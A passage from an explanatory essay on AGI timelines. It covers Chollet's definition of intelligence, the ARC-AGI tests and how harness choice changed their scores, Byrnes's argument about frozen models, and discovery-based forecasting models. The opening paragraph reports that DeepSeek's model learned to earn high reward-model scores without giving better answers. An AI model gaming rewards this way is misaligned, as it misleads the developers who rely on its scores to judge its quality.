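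This kind of work also provides the least feedback for reinforcement learning. A program can check a proof in minutes, which lets developers reward thousands of attempts. Experts may take months to decide whether a research project was worth doing, and they often disagree. Developers could train a model to predict the experts' verdicts and use those predictions as rewards. DeepSeek tried something similar for general helpfulness, with a model that predicted which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek found that too much training on those rewards taught its model to earn high scores without giving better answers, so it used them only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage.

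## Learning new concepts from little data

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but they do so after training on far more text than any person could read. François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that such results mostly show skill, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn new skills quickly and with little practice. If he is right, more records of what people did would give a model more skills without making it a better learner, which would support premise 4.

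### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's definition comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It rates a system by how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much it has practised) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from that practice). In simplified form, each task adds to the rating

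value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two people with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is about ten times as intelligent if their background counts for little. A system with unlimited practice could become very skilled with almost no intelligence.

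Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a real system, because it depends on the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method exists for finding those programs. His tests are a practical substitute.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it agrees that efficient learning is one sign of it. A more practical objection is that a patient choosing a surgeon cares how well she operates, regardless of how many operations she needed to learn. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, a slow learner with a wide enough range of skills might qualify. The ARC Prize Foundation instead defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The two definitions differ least for work that keeps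 changing, because existing skills soon stop being enough.

### Three versions of one test

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with his definition, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to remove everything except the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Two people who took the private test scored 97 and 98 per cent.

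Language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that developers scaled up pretrained models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score by any method was only about 34 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the latest version, adds that the pretrained models of March 2026 still do poorly unless they can reason at length or adapt to the puzzle. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because so much more pretraining barely raised the models' scores on puzzles that take a person about 30 seconds.

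Other methods soon succeeded. In the foundation's 2024 competition, a team reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model trains a little further on the examples in the test puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent. Premise 5 was false, so anyone who had accepted premise 4 on the evidence of ARC-AGI-1 and concluded that the puzzles would long remain too hard for AI would have been wrong within a year.

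ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The foundation tested more than 400 people to make sure that humans could solve every puzzle, though not necessarily all by the same person. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reported that Claude 3.7 scored 0.0 per cent at launch and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 per cent.

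ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, so players need only basic notions like gravity, symmetry and the persistence of objects. They also checked that a million random moves would not get past any level after the first.

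| Version | Task | Time for a person | Early AI score | Recent AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer one rule from examples | About 30 seconds | 0% (GPT-3) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer and combine several rules | About 5 minutes | 0–1.3% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goal of a game | A few minutes for most games | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

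The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from the foundation's own tests in July 2026, and Google announced the one for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

Practice on similar puzzles may explain much of the high scores on the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

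Narrow systems can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained on ARC data alone, solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. That is the company's own result. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short rules, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. The program has built-in notions about shapes and patterns, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. Neither system can do much else, so a good score on these puzzles is poor evidence of general ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly warns that Chollet's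 whole approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### One model, two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent in March 2026 to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same private games when run with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

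| Astra's reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises a long history to fit in the model's working memory, a step called compaction.

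OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown the effect about five weeks earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth.

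So much of the apparent inability to learn was a failure to remember. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's settings and no reasoning effort than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, since those scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a very large gain for two models released a few months apart.

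It is less clear which score is the better comparison with people. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, which is a reason to use the score from the harness that preserves reasoning. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

The scores compare the number of moves a player makes with a human baseline, so slow progress lowers the score even if the player solves every game. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, though it calculated this one from the official records of play. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level on average, according to ARC Prize.

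### What near-perfect scores leave open

Astra's result refutes one version of Chollet's argument, that systems built on language models cannot learn unfamiliar rules as efficiently as people do. Once a model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve. Astra kept track of each game in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and the planned order of moves. These notes formed a small causal model in the sense used earlier, which Astra built by acting and watching the results.

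Chollet's definition still holds, because experience in his formula includes everything the model learned beforehand as well as its moves within a game. Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. A person who beats a new card game in five minutes after a lifetime of card games is showing skill as well as quick learning, and the test can't show how much each contributes to Astra's results.

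The games are also tidier than most work. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, who designs games for the test, had said months before that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI had arrived. The foundation therefore can't fairly be accused of changing its mind. But this position makes the tests one-sided, because low scores count as evidence that AGI is far off, while high scores lead to a harder test. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve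 themselves.

Chollet has changed his views more than his definition required. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he told Fast Company that rapid gains on it would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. Those gains came within six months. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he now says that progress has been twice as fast as he expected, and has brought forward his forecast of AGI. His remark about pretraining may still be right, since GPT-6 Astra's developers did much more than pretrain it.

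### How much a child hears and a model reads

Outside games, the usual evidence that people learn more efficiently than language models is how little language they need. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, allows at most 100 million words, roughly the most a child has heard by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as much.

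The comparison is unfair to the model partly because children also learn by seeing and touching. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly twice the size of Llama 3's training text. Most of this visual data is repetitive, though, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

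Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data, which is far too little to hold the facts in a model's training data. But it could hold a good learning method and a useful starting structure. If these account for much of the difference, there is a far more efficient way to learn that AI researchers have not yet found. It would be a research idea in the sense used here, and its absence supports premise 5 only until someone finds it.

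LeCun makes a similar comparison with driving. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he says, whereas developers have billions of hours of recorded driving and still lack a car that can drive itself everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answers that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Chollet's formula includes this earlier training as experience. The answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the teenager can apply those 17 years to driving a car when they contained very little driving.

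### How much text is left

Inefficient learning matters more because the supply of text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for poor quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to be using all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

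The central estimate of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times what Llama 3 used. By the corrected 2022 scaling law, training a model of Chinchilla's size on 300 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would lower its loss by about 0.021, half as much as the tenfold increase in the earlier example did. A larger model would gain more from its size, but public text alone can't provide many more increases like those that took models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

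Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how far this could go in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where they fixed the data at 200 million tokens and let computation grow:

1. They trained on the same text many times and made the models larger. After a while the models overfitted, meaning that they got worse on new text.
2. They increased weight decay, the penalty on large parameters that also matters for grokking, to about 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then kept improving.
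3. They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further.

They estimated that the combined method could, at its limit, match a standard one with 5.17 times as much data. They then trained a model an eighth of the size to imitate the group, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging. Their fitted curves suggest the gain would persist with more data, but 200 million tokens is a tiny amount by commercial standards, and nobody has published such a test with trillions.

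Under the same scaling law, a fivefold gain would give a model like Chinchilla most of the benefit of ten times the data. But it would leave nearly all of the gap between models and children, and it wouldn't add reasons that are missing from the text.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen models

Even a model that learned efficiently from all this text would stop learning when its training ended. In a March 2026 essay, Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who doubts that language models can invent new concepts and build on them, explained why he thinks this matters. He presents it as a narrow point about imitation learning and warns readers not to conclude from it that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

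He starts from the idea that human learning is a lasting change in the brain. Someone who spends 20 years in a field develops new ways of thinking about it, and no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the same ability at once. He distinguishes this from keeping track of information, which is what longer prompts and better note-taking systems mainly improve.

Byrnes then considers a reinforcement-learning program that starts out playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million steps. Suppose developers train a language-model-style network on the whole process to predict each move, then freeze its parameters and let it play. The network may well reproduce the play in its training data, but Byrnes doubts that it would go on to improve beyond the best of that play, as the original program could if it kept running.

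The reason is that the original improved by changing its parameters a little at each step, with every change building on the last. The frozen imitator can't change its own parameters, so it would have to represent all those changes in its activations, the temporary values a network calculates as it processes input. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by simulating the original program exactly. Byrnes thinks a real network could imitate a few steps of learning this way, but not millions.

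The imitator could understand every move and still lack the process that produced better moves. This problem differs from causal confusion, in which an imitator learns the wrong cause of an action.

The last part of the argument concerns depth. A language model calculates each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Some ideas have to be learned in order. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires some grasp of matrices and of what it means to multiply a vector by a matrix. If a model learned these ideas in training, they are stored in its parameters and it can use them at once. If they all first appear in its prompt, the model must build the whole sequence within its layers, and must do so again for every token.

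Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a body of text, then train a model from scratch on what remains. Without changing the model's parameters, they put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask hard questions whose answers are not in the books. He predicts that the model would fail and be unable to develop the subject further. A person with the same books, a notepad and a few months could make progress, because her brain would change as she studied.

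Byrnes says that nobody has run this experiment, and it would be hard to do well. Modern physics, statistics and computing all use linear algebra, so removing it from the training data would remove much else. Using only text from before mathematicians developed the subject would leave too little to train a strong model, and the model might fail simply because it was weak. A better design would compare two copies of the model, one with the textbooks in its prompt and the other with further training on them. If only the second could solve the problems, Byrnes would have good evidence that the first failed because its parameters were frozen.

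For now he relies on indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests that a model's understanding comes mainly from that data. Models also do worse on unusual private software than on familiar kinds of software. Both facts fit his account, but they would also be true if models learned reasonably well from their prompts and did better with prior training, as people do.

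### Whether notes can replace learning

Readers' main reply was that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It can write down an intermediate conclusion, which then becomes part of its input, so the first layer can start from what the last layer worked out. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens has up to a million layers of calculation in sequence. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write the explanations that are easiest for it to use later.

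Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook. If the model can't understand the chapter on eigenvectors in one pass, it won't understand its own notes on them either, since it reads both with the same parameters. He compared this to sending a student's notes back in time to her before the course began, when she would still have to learn the material.

That seems too strong as a general rule. Notes can replace a hard explanation with an easier one, and the model need not redo every earlier step if it can rely on the result. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. When processing later tokens, the model can use some of those activations directly, but each layer has access only to those from lower layers, so the most developed ideas are available only late in the next pass.

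Astra's parameters stayed fixed while it played, so its games offer a modest test of whether a frozen model can learn new concepts. It learned new rules, wrote them down and combined them on later levels, as the critics said a frozen model could. It also scored higher when it kept its private reasoning, which shows how much a fuller record can help. Yet most of these games take a person only a few minutes to learn, and their rules build on familiar notions such as blocking and rotation. Byrnes would probably call this combining known ideas. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 is comparable to linear algebra, which took mathematicians generations to develop.

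Other readers pointed to experiments in which networks appeared to learn a whole learning method by imitation, and debated whether the student network ever did better than its teacher. One reader took a student's faster improvement as proof, then agreed with Byrnes that the graph didn't show this, because the student might have seen the teacher's later and better play during training. Byrnes proposed a cleaner test, in which researchers stop recording the teacher well before it finishes improving and see whether the student improves past that point. Another reader reported a small success of roughly this kind, in which a network that had imitated 50 steps of a simple method for choosing among slot machines kept learning to step 100. The result is informal and the problem very easy, but it shows that this kind of learning is possible in principle and that the obstacle is scale.

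Lampinen and colleagues' imitator learned how to find causes by experiment. But each cause it found was a link between a few variables, and it did not need to build one new concept on top of another.

### Changing the parameters after training

Developers could avoid the problem by letting the parameters change. One well-established technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a trained model's large tables of parameters alone and adds a small correction to each:

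new table = W + BA

Here W is the original table, and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters. With a thickness of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 parameters, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Producing such a correction normally takes many training steps. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to read a document and produce the correction almost at once. The model can then use the document's contents without having it in the prompt. Byrnes said this was not what he means by continual learning, because it moves information from a document into the parameters, whereas he wants to see a system build new concepts on earlier ones without any obvious limit. Other readers suggested that much larger corrections might allow this, but nobody in the discussion could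 show that they would.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it and train on the result. They used reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of text that led to better answers afterwards. The model then answered 47.0 per cent of questions about the passage correctly without the passage in view, compared with 33.5 per cent when it had trained on the passage alone. But when it learned several passages in succession, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason why commercial models don't keep training on what they encounter.

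Test-time training, which greatly improved performance on the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, also changes a model's parameters after pretraining. It adapts the model to the puzzles it is currently solving, so the method doesn't have to preserve what the model learns over months of varied work.

A slower route already exists. Models can work for months using notes, and developers can include the best of that work in the next model's training data. The series of models then learns even though no single model does. Byrnes doubts that language models could add truly new concepts to their own parameters this way without people involved. When a reader suggested that recent success with machine-checked proofs was evidence against this, he replied that the proof checker had determined what was right, and that human mathematicians had managed without one for centuries.

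These replies largely concede what Byrnes set out to prove. He expects someone to eventually invent a system that keeps learning, and its developers to program the updates to its parameters explicitly instead of hoping it learns to do this by imitating people. If so, records of human behaviour are the wrong source for the ability to learn, however many developers collect. This supports premises 3 and 4 for one very important ability. It does not support premise 5, because researchers can already change a model's parameters after training, but they lack a way to do it repeatedly without damaging what the model knows.

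## What missing ideas would do to AGI timelines

If AGI needs something that scaling cannot provide, such as a way for models to keep learning without losing what they already know, its date depends on when someone has the missing idea, how long developers take to make it work at full scale, and how many more ideas they need afterwards. A forecaster cannot work out any of these just from knowing that scaling is not enough. The idea could already be in a paper that few people have read, or nobody might have it for another fifty years.

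### If two ideas are missing

Take a forecaster who believes AGI will arrive within ten years if it needs no new idea. Otherwise, she thinks it needs two, and that researchers find ideas of this size at random, once every five years on average. She can use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If researchers make an average of m discoveries in a given period, the chance that they make at least two is

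1 − (1 + m)e^(−m)

Over ten years m is 2, which gives 59 per cent. If q is her probability that AGI needs no new idea, her chance of AGI within ten years is q + (1 − q) × 0.59. That is about 80 per cent if q is 0.5. If q is 0.1, she is 90 per cent sure that scaling will fall short, but her chance of AGI within ten years is still about 63 per cent.

The number of missing ideas and the rate of discovery matter more than q. The table gives the chance that researchers find all the missing ideas within ten years.

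| Ideas needed | One every 10 years | One every 5 years | Three every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 71% |

The last column uses triple the original rate, which might happen if AI took over much of the research. At that rate, the forecaster's chance of AGI within ten years rises to about 99 per cent if q is 0.5 and 98 per cent if q is 0.1, so her opinion of scaling hardly affects her forecast.

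The example assumes that AGI is certain to arrive within ten years if no idea is missing. If the chance of that were only 50 per cent, the 80 per cent would fall to 55. The example also allows no time for development. If each idea takes two years to implement, and nobody can find the second until the first is working, only six of the ten years are left for searching. The chance of finding and implementing both ideas then falls from 59 to 34 per cent. AI's help would also probably grow over time. If the tripling began only after five years, the 99 per cent would fall to 95.

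The rate of discovery is also unlikely to be steady. A promising idea attracts researchers and money, and a few disappointing years could drive both away. Shortages of chips or a deliberate slowdown could delay AGI even after researchers had found every idea they needed. Most importantly, nobody knows whether the number of missing ideas is two. Several forecasters have tried to replace such guesses with evidence from the history of research.

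### Counting the discoveries so far

The Median Group, a small research organization, built a timelines model in the late 2010s that assumed AGI requires new theoretical breakthroughs. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves what AI can do without using more resources, a definition intended to separate the effect of new ideas from that of more computing power. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and recorded who made each one.

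Epoch AI explains the method in a review of forecasts made up to 2022. The model uses a list of discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 network design widely used for language before the transformer, which underlies today's language models. It fits a straight line to the number of these discoveries since 1945. A user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line until it reaches the total implied by that guess.

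If the insights researchers found between 1945 and 2019 were half of what AGI needs, finding the other half at the same pace would take another 74 years, until 2093. If they were 80 per cent, the rest would take about 18 years, until 2037.

Users who don't want to guess a single share can use a Pareto distribution, which gives some probability to totals many times larger than the number found so far. In a simplified version with 2019 as the starting point, the chance of AGI by year t is

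1 − (74 / (t − 1945))^α

where α is a positive constant. The smaller α is, the more likely it is that nearly all the work lies ahead. Epoch's table puts the model's output at 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Epoch estimated some of the figures in its table by fitting a curve. In the simplified formula, an α of 0.23 gives nearly the same results, with a median around 3450. It also implies a 59 per cent chance that AGI needs at least ten times as many insights as researchers had found by 2019.

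The late date therefore comes mostly from the prior, the assumption made before looking at the evidence. With α = 1, the same history gives a median of 2093 and a 30 per cent chance by 2050. The list of discoveries can help estimate the pace, but it contains no information about how many discoveries the finished list will contain.

Epoch notes that the straight line may also be too optimistic, if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, or too pessimistic, if growing investment speeds up research. People often recognise an important idea only years later, so any list of important ideas probably has too few recent entries. When eight Epoch staff members weighted five formal models by how much they trusted them, they gave the insights model 3 per cent of the weight on average, and two gave it none.

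### Learning from years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to avoid guessing how much of the work remained. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that AGI does not yet exist. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

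He started with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that something will happen for the first time. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 years of failure by 2020, this gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50 per cent probability, and within ten years with 91 per cent, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out. Davidson therefore replaced the 50 per cent with a more sensible first-trial probability, 1/X. In his preferred version, the chance of AGI in the next m years after n years of failure is

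m / (X + n + m − 1)

He chose X by looking at how long people had taken to achieve comparable things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and favoured values between 100 and 1,000. With X = 300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 per cent. Without the 64 years of failure, it would have been 5 per cent. **Those years are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away**, unless somebody had good reason to expect it early.

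Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson used versions in which a trial was a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years researchers had worked on AI, or in the computation used to develop the largest system. Both were growing fast, so these versions had many more trials in the period up to 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
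| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He combined the three with a 10 per cent starting probability that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

Davidson also considered a version of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, some in a fixed order. This is close to the claim that several ideas are missing. This version made AGI much less likely in the first decades of research but barely changed the chance by 2036, because it did not assume how many achievements were still to come. To justify a later date, a sceptic has to argue that most of them are still to come.

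The method is designed to ignore what AI systems can do. In its 2022 explanation, Epoch described this as a weakness that made the near-term forecasts too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. That criticism is now out of date, since including evidence about today's capabilities would probably raise the estimate for 2036.

### Alexander's list of paradigms

Scott Alexander uses a simpler version of the same reasoning on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI, and asks how soon a new paradigm (a basically different approach) might come along. His list of past landmarks runs:

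- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and language models
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: reasoning at length before answering

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of five years or less. These numbers follow from the Pareto formula with α = 1, so Alexander and the Median Group differ mainly in how much they assume is left to discover.

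His rule's estimate depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. If it ranks with the multi-layer networks of 1967, the median wait is 59 years, with a 25 per cent chance that the idea arrives within about 20. The average rate of discovery also depends heavily on the starting date. Three of his landmarks came after 2010, which gives the rate used in the worked example, about one every five years. Counting from 1967 gives four in 59 years, and at that rate the chance of two discoveries within ten years is only about 15 per cent.

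A new paradigm may also not be the right one. Alexander's list contains only the successes that led to today's language models, and most of them solved a different problem from the one sceptics now point to. For example, a method that made training ten times cheaper could belong on the list even if it didn't help a model learn after training.

He has a good reply to the worry that a new idea would take many years to develop. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. He also suggests that AI companies already have proposals for new paradigms but have little reason to risk money on them while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, they would try these proposals and then continue scaling from where they had left off. This is plausible for an idea that can use the same chips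 and data, but it assumes that one of the existing proposals would work.

### Extending the trend

Most recent forecasts extend a trend in computing power or capabilities instead of counting discoveries. They assume that new ideas will keep arriving at about the pace that produced the trend. Epoch's 2022 review shows how much the choice of method matters, covering the two discovery-based models alongside a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computation AGI would need from comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

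| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Epoch's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's comparison with biology | 8% | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| Davidson's priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 28% |
| Median Group's insights model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 3% |

The methods give nearly the same forecasts for 2030 but very different ones for 2050. Their targets also differ, since Cotra forecast AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch suggests that the late dates correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs nobody has yet foreseen.

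The most detailed trend forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) works in three stages:

1. It extends METR's time horizons to estimate when an AI system could replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI. The group calls this an Automated Coder.
2. It estimates how long AI would then take to match the best human at research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
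3. It simulates how quickly AI would improve once it did all the research on itself.

The first stage adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for faster research as AI does more of the work. It also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Without that speed-up, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034, under the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. If he instead assumes that the horizon doubles steadily every four months, as it seemed to be doing recently, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030.

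The time horizon grew through the arrival of chatbots, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so extending the trend assumes more inventions of that kind. If the next obstacle is harder than those were, growth will slow, and we could not predict this from the trend alone. AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk. It says that a trend can reasonably be expected to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far, which is another use of Lindy's law, and that it would not confidently extend this one for thirty years.

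The training-data argument bears on the model's treatment of data progress, which Eli Lifland, another of its developers, notes is assumed to be proportional to progress on algorithms. He thinks that modelling data separately would make his dates a little later, at least if synthetic data proves hard to rely on. For this reason and because of possible mistakes in the model, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. If premises 2 and 3 are right, modelling data separately may delay his dates by more than he thinks.

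### What the missing ideas might be

Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough disagree about how much is missing, and their dates differ accordingly.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the field is returning to an age of research because pretraining data is limited. He called 2012 to 2020 an earlier age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could spend more on pretraining and be fairly sure of a better model. Researchers now have very large computers, but he did not believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

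Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. Yet he estimated that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. He holds something close to premises 3 and 4 but doesn't expect AGI to arrive very late.

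Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that developers should push scaling as far as they can because it will be at least a major part of AGI. He thinks one or two further breakthroughs may also be needed, and mentions continual learning, long-term planning and the way models can solve very hard problems and then fail easy ones. In May 2025 he still expected AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, shortly after 2030. That forecast is consistent with a need for one or two more breakthroughs if they come about as often as they have since 2010.

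Yann LeCun thinks the field needs a bigger change. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and predict the important features of what happens next instead of every detail. Astral Codex Ten notes that LeCun still expects the answer to come from deep learning, whereas Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander's rule therefore gives a shorter median wait for LeCun's kind of idea than for Marcus's.

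### The price of more reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a sceptical conclusion by a different route, which depends on cost and not on what is missing from the data. In an October 2025 essay, he asked how much further developers could scale reinforcement learning. He compared it with giving a model more computation while it answers:

1. On a test such as AIME, raising a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent typically takes about 100 times as much computation per answer.
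2. OpenAI's graphs for its o1 and o3 models suggest that the same gain takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.
3. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times as much computation per answer is worth about as much as 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
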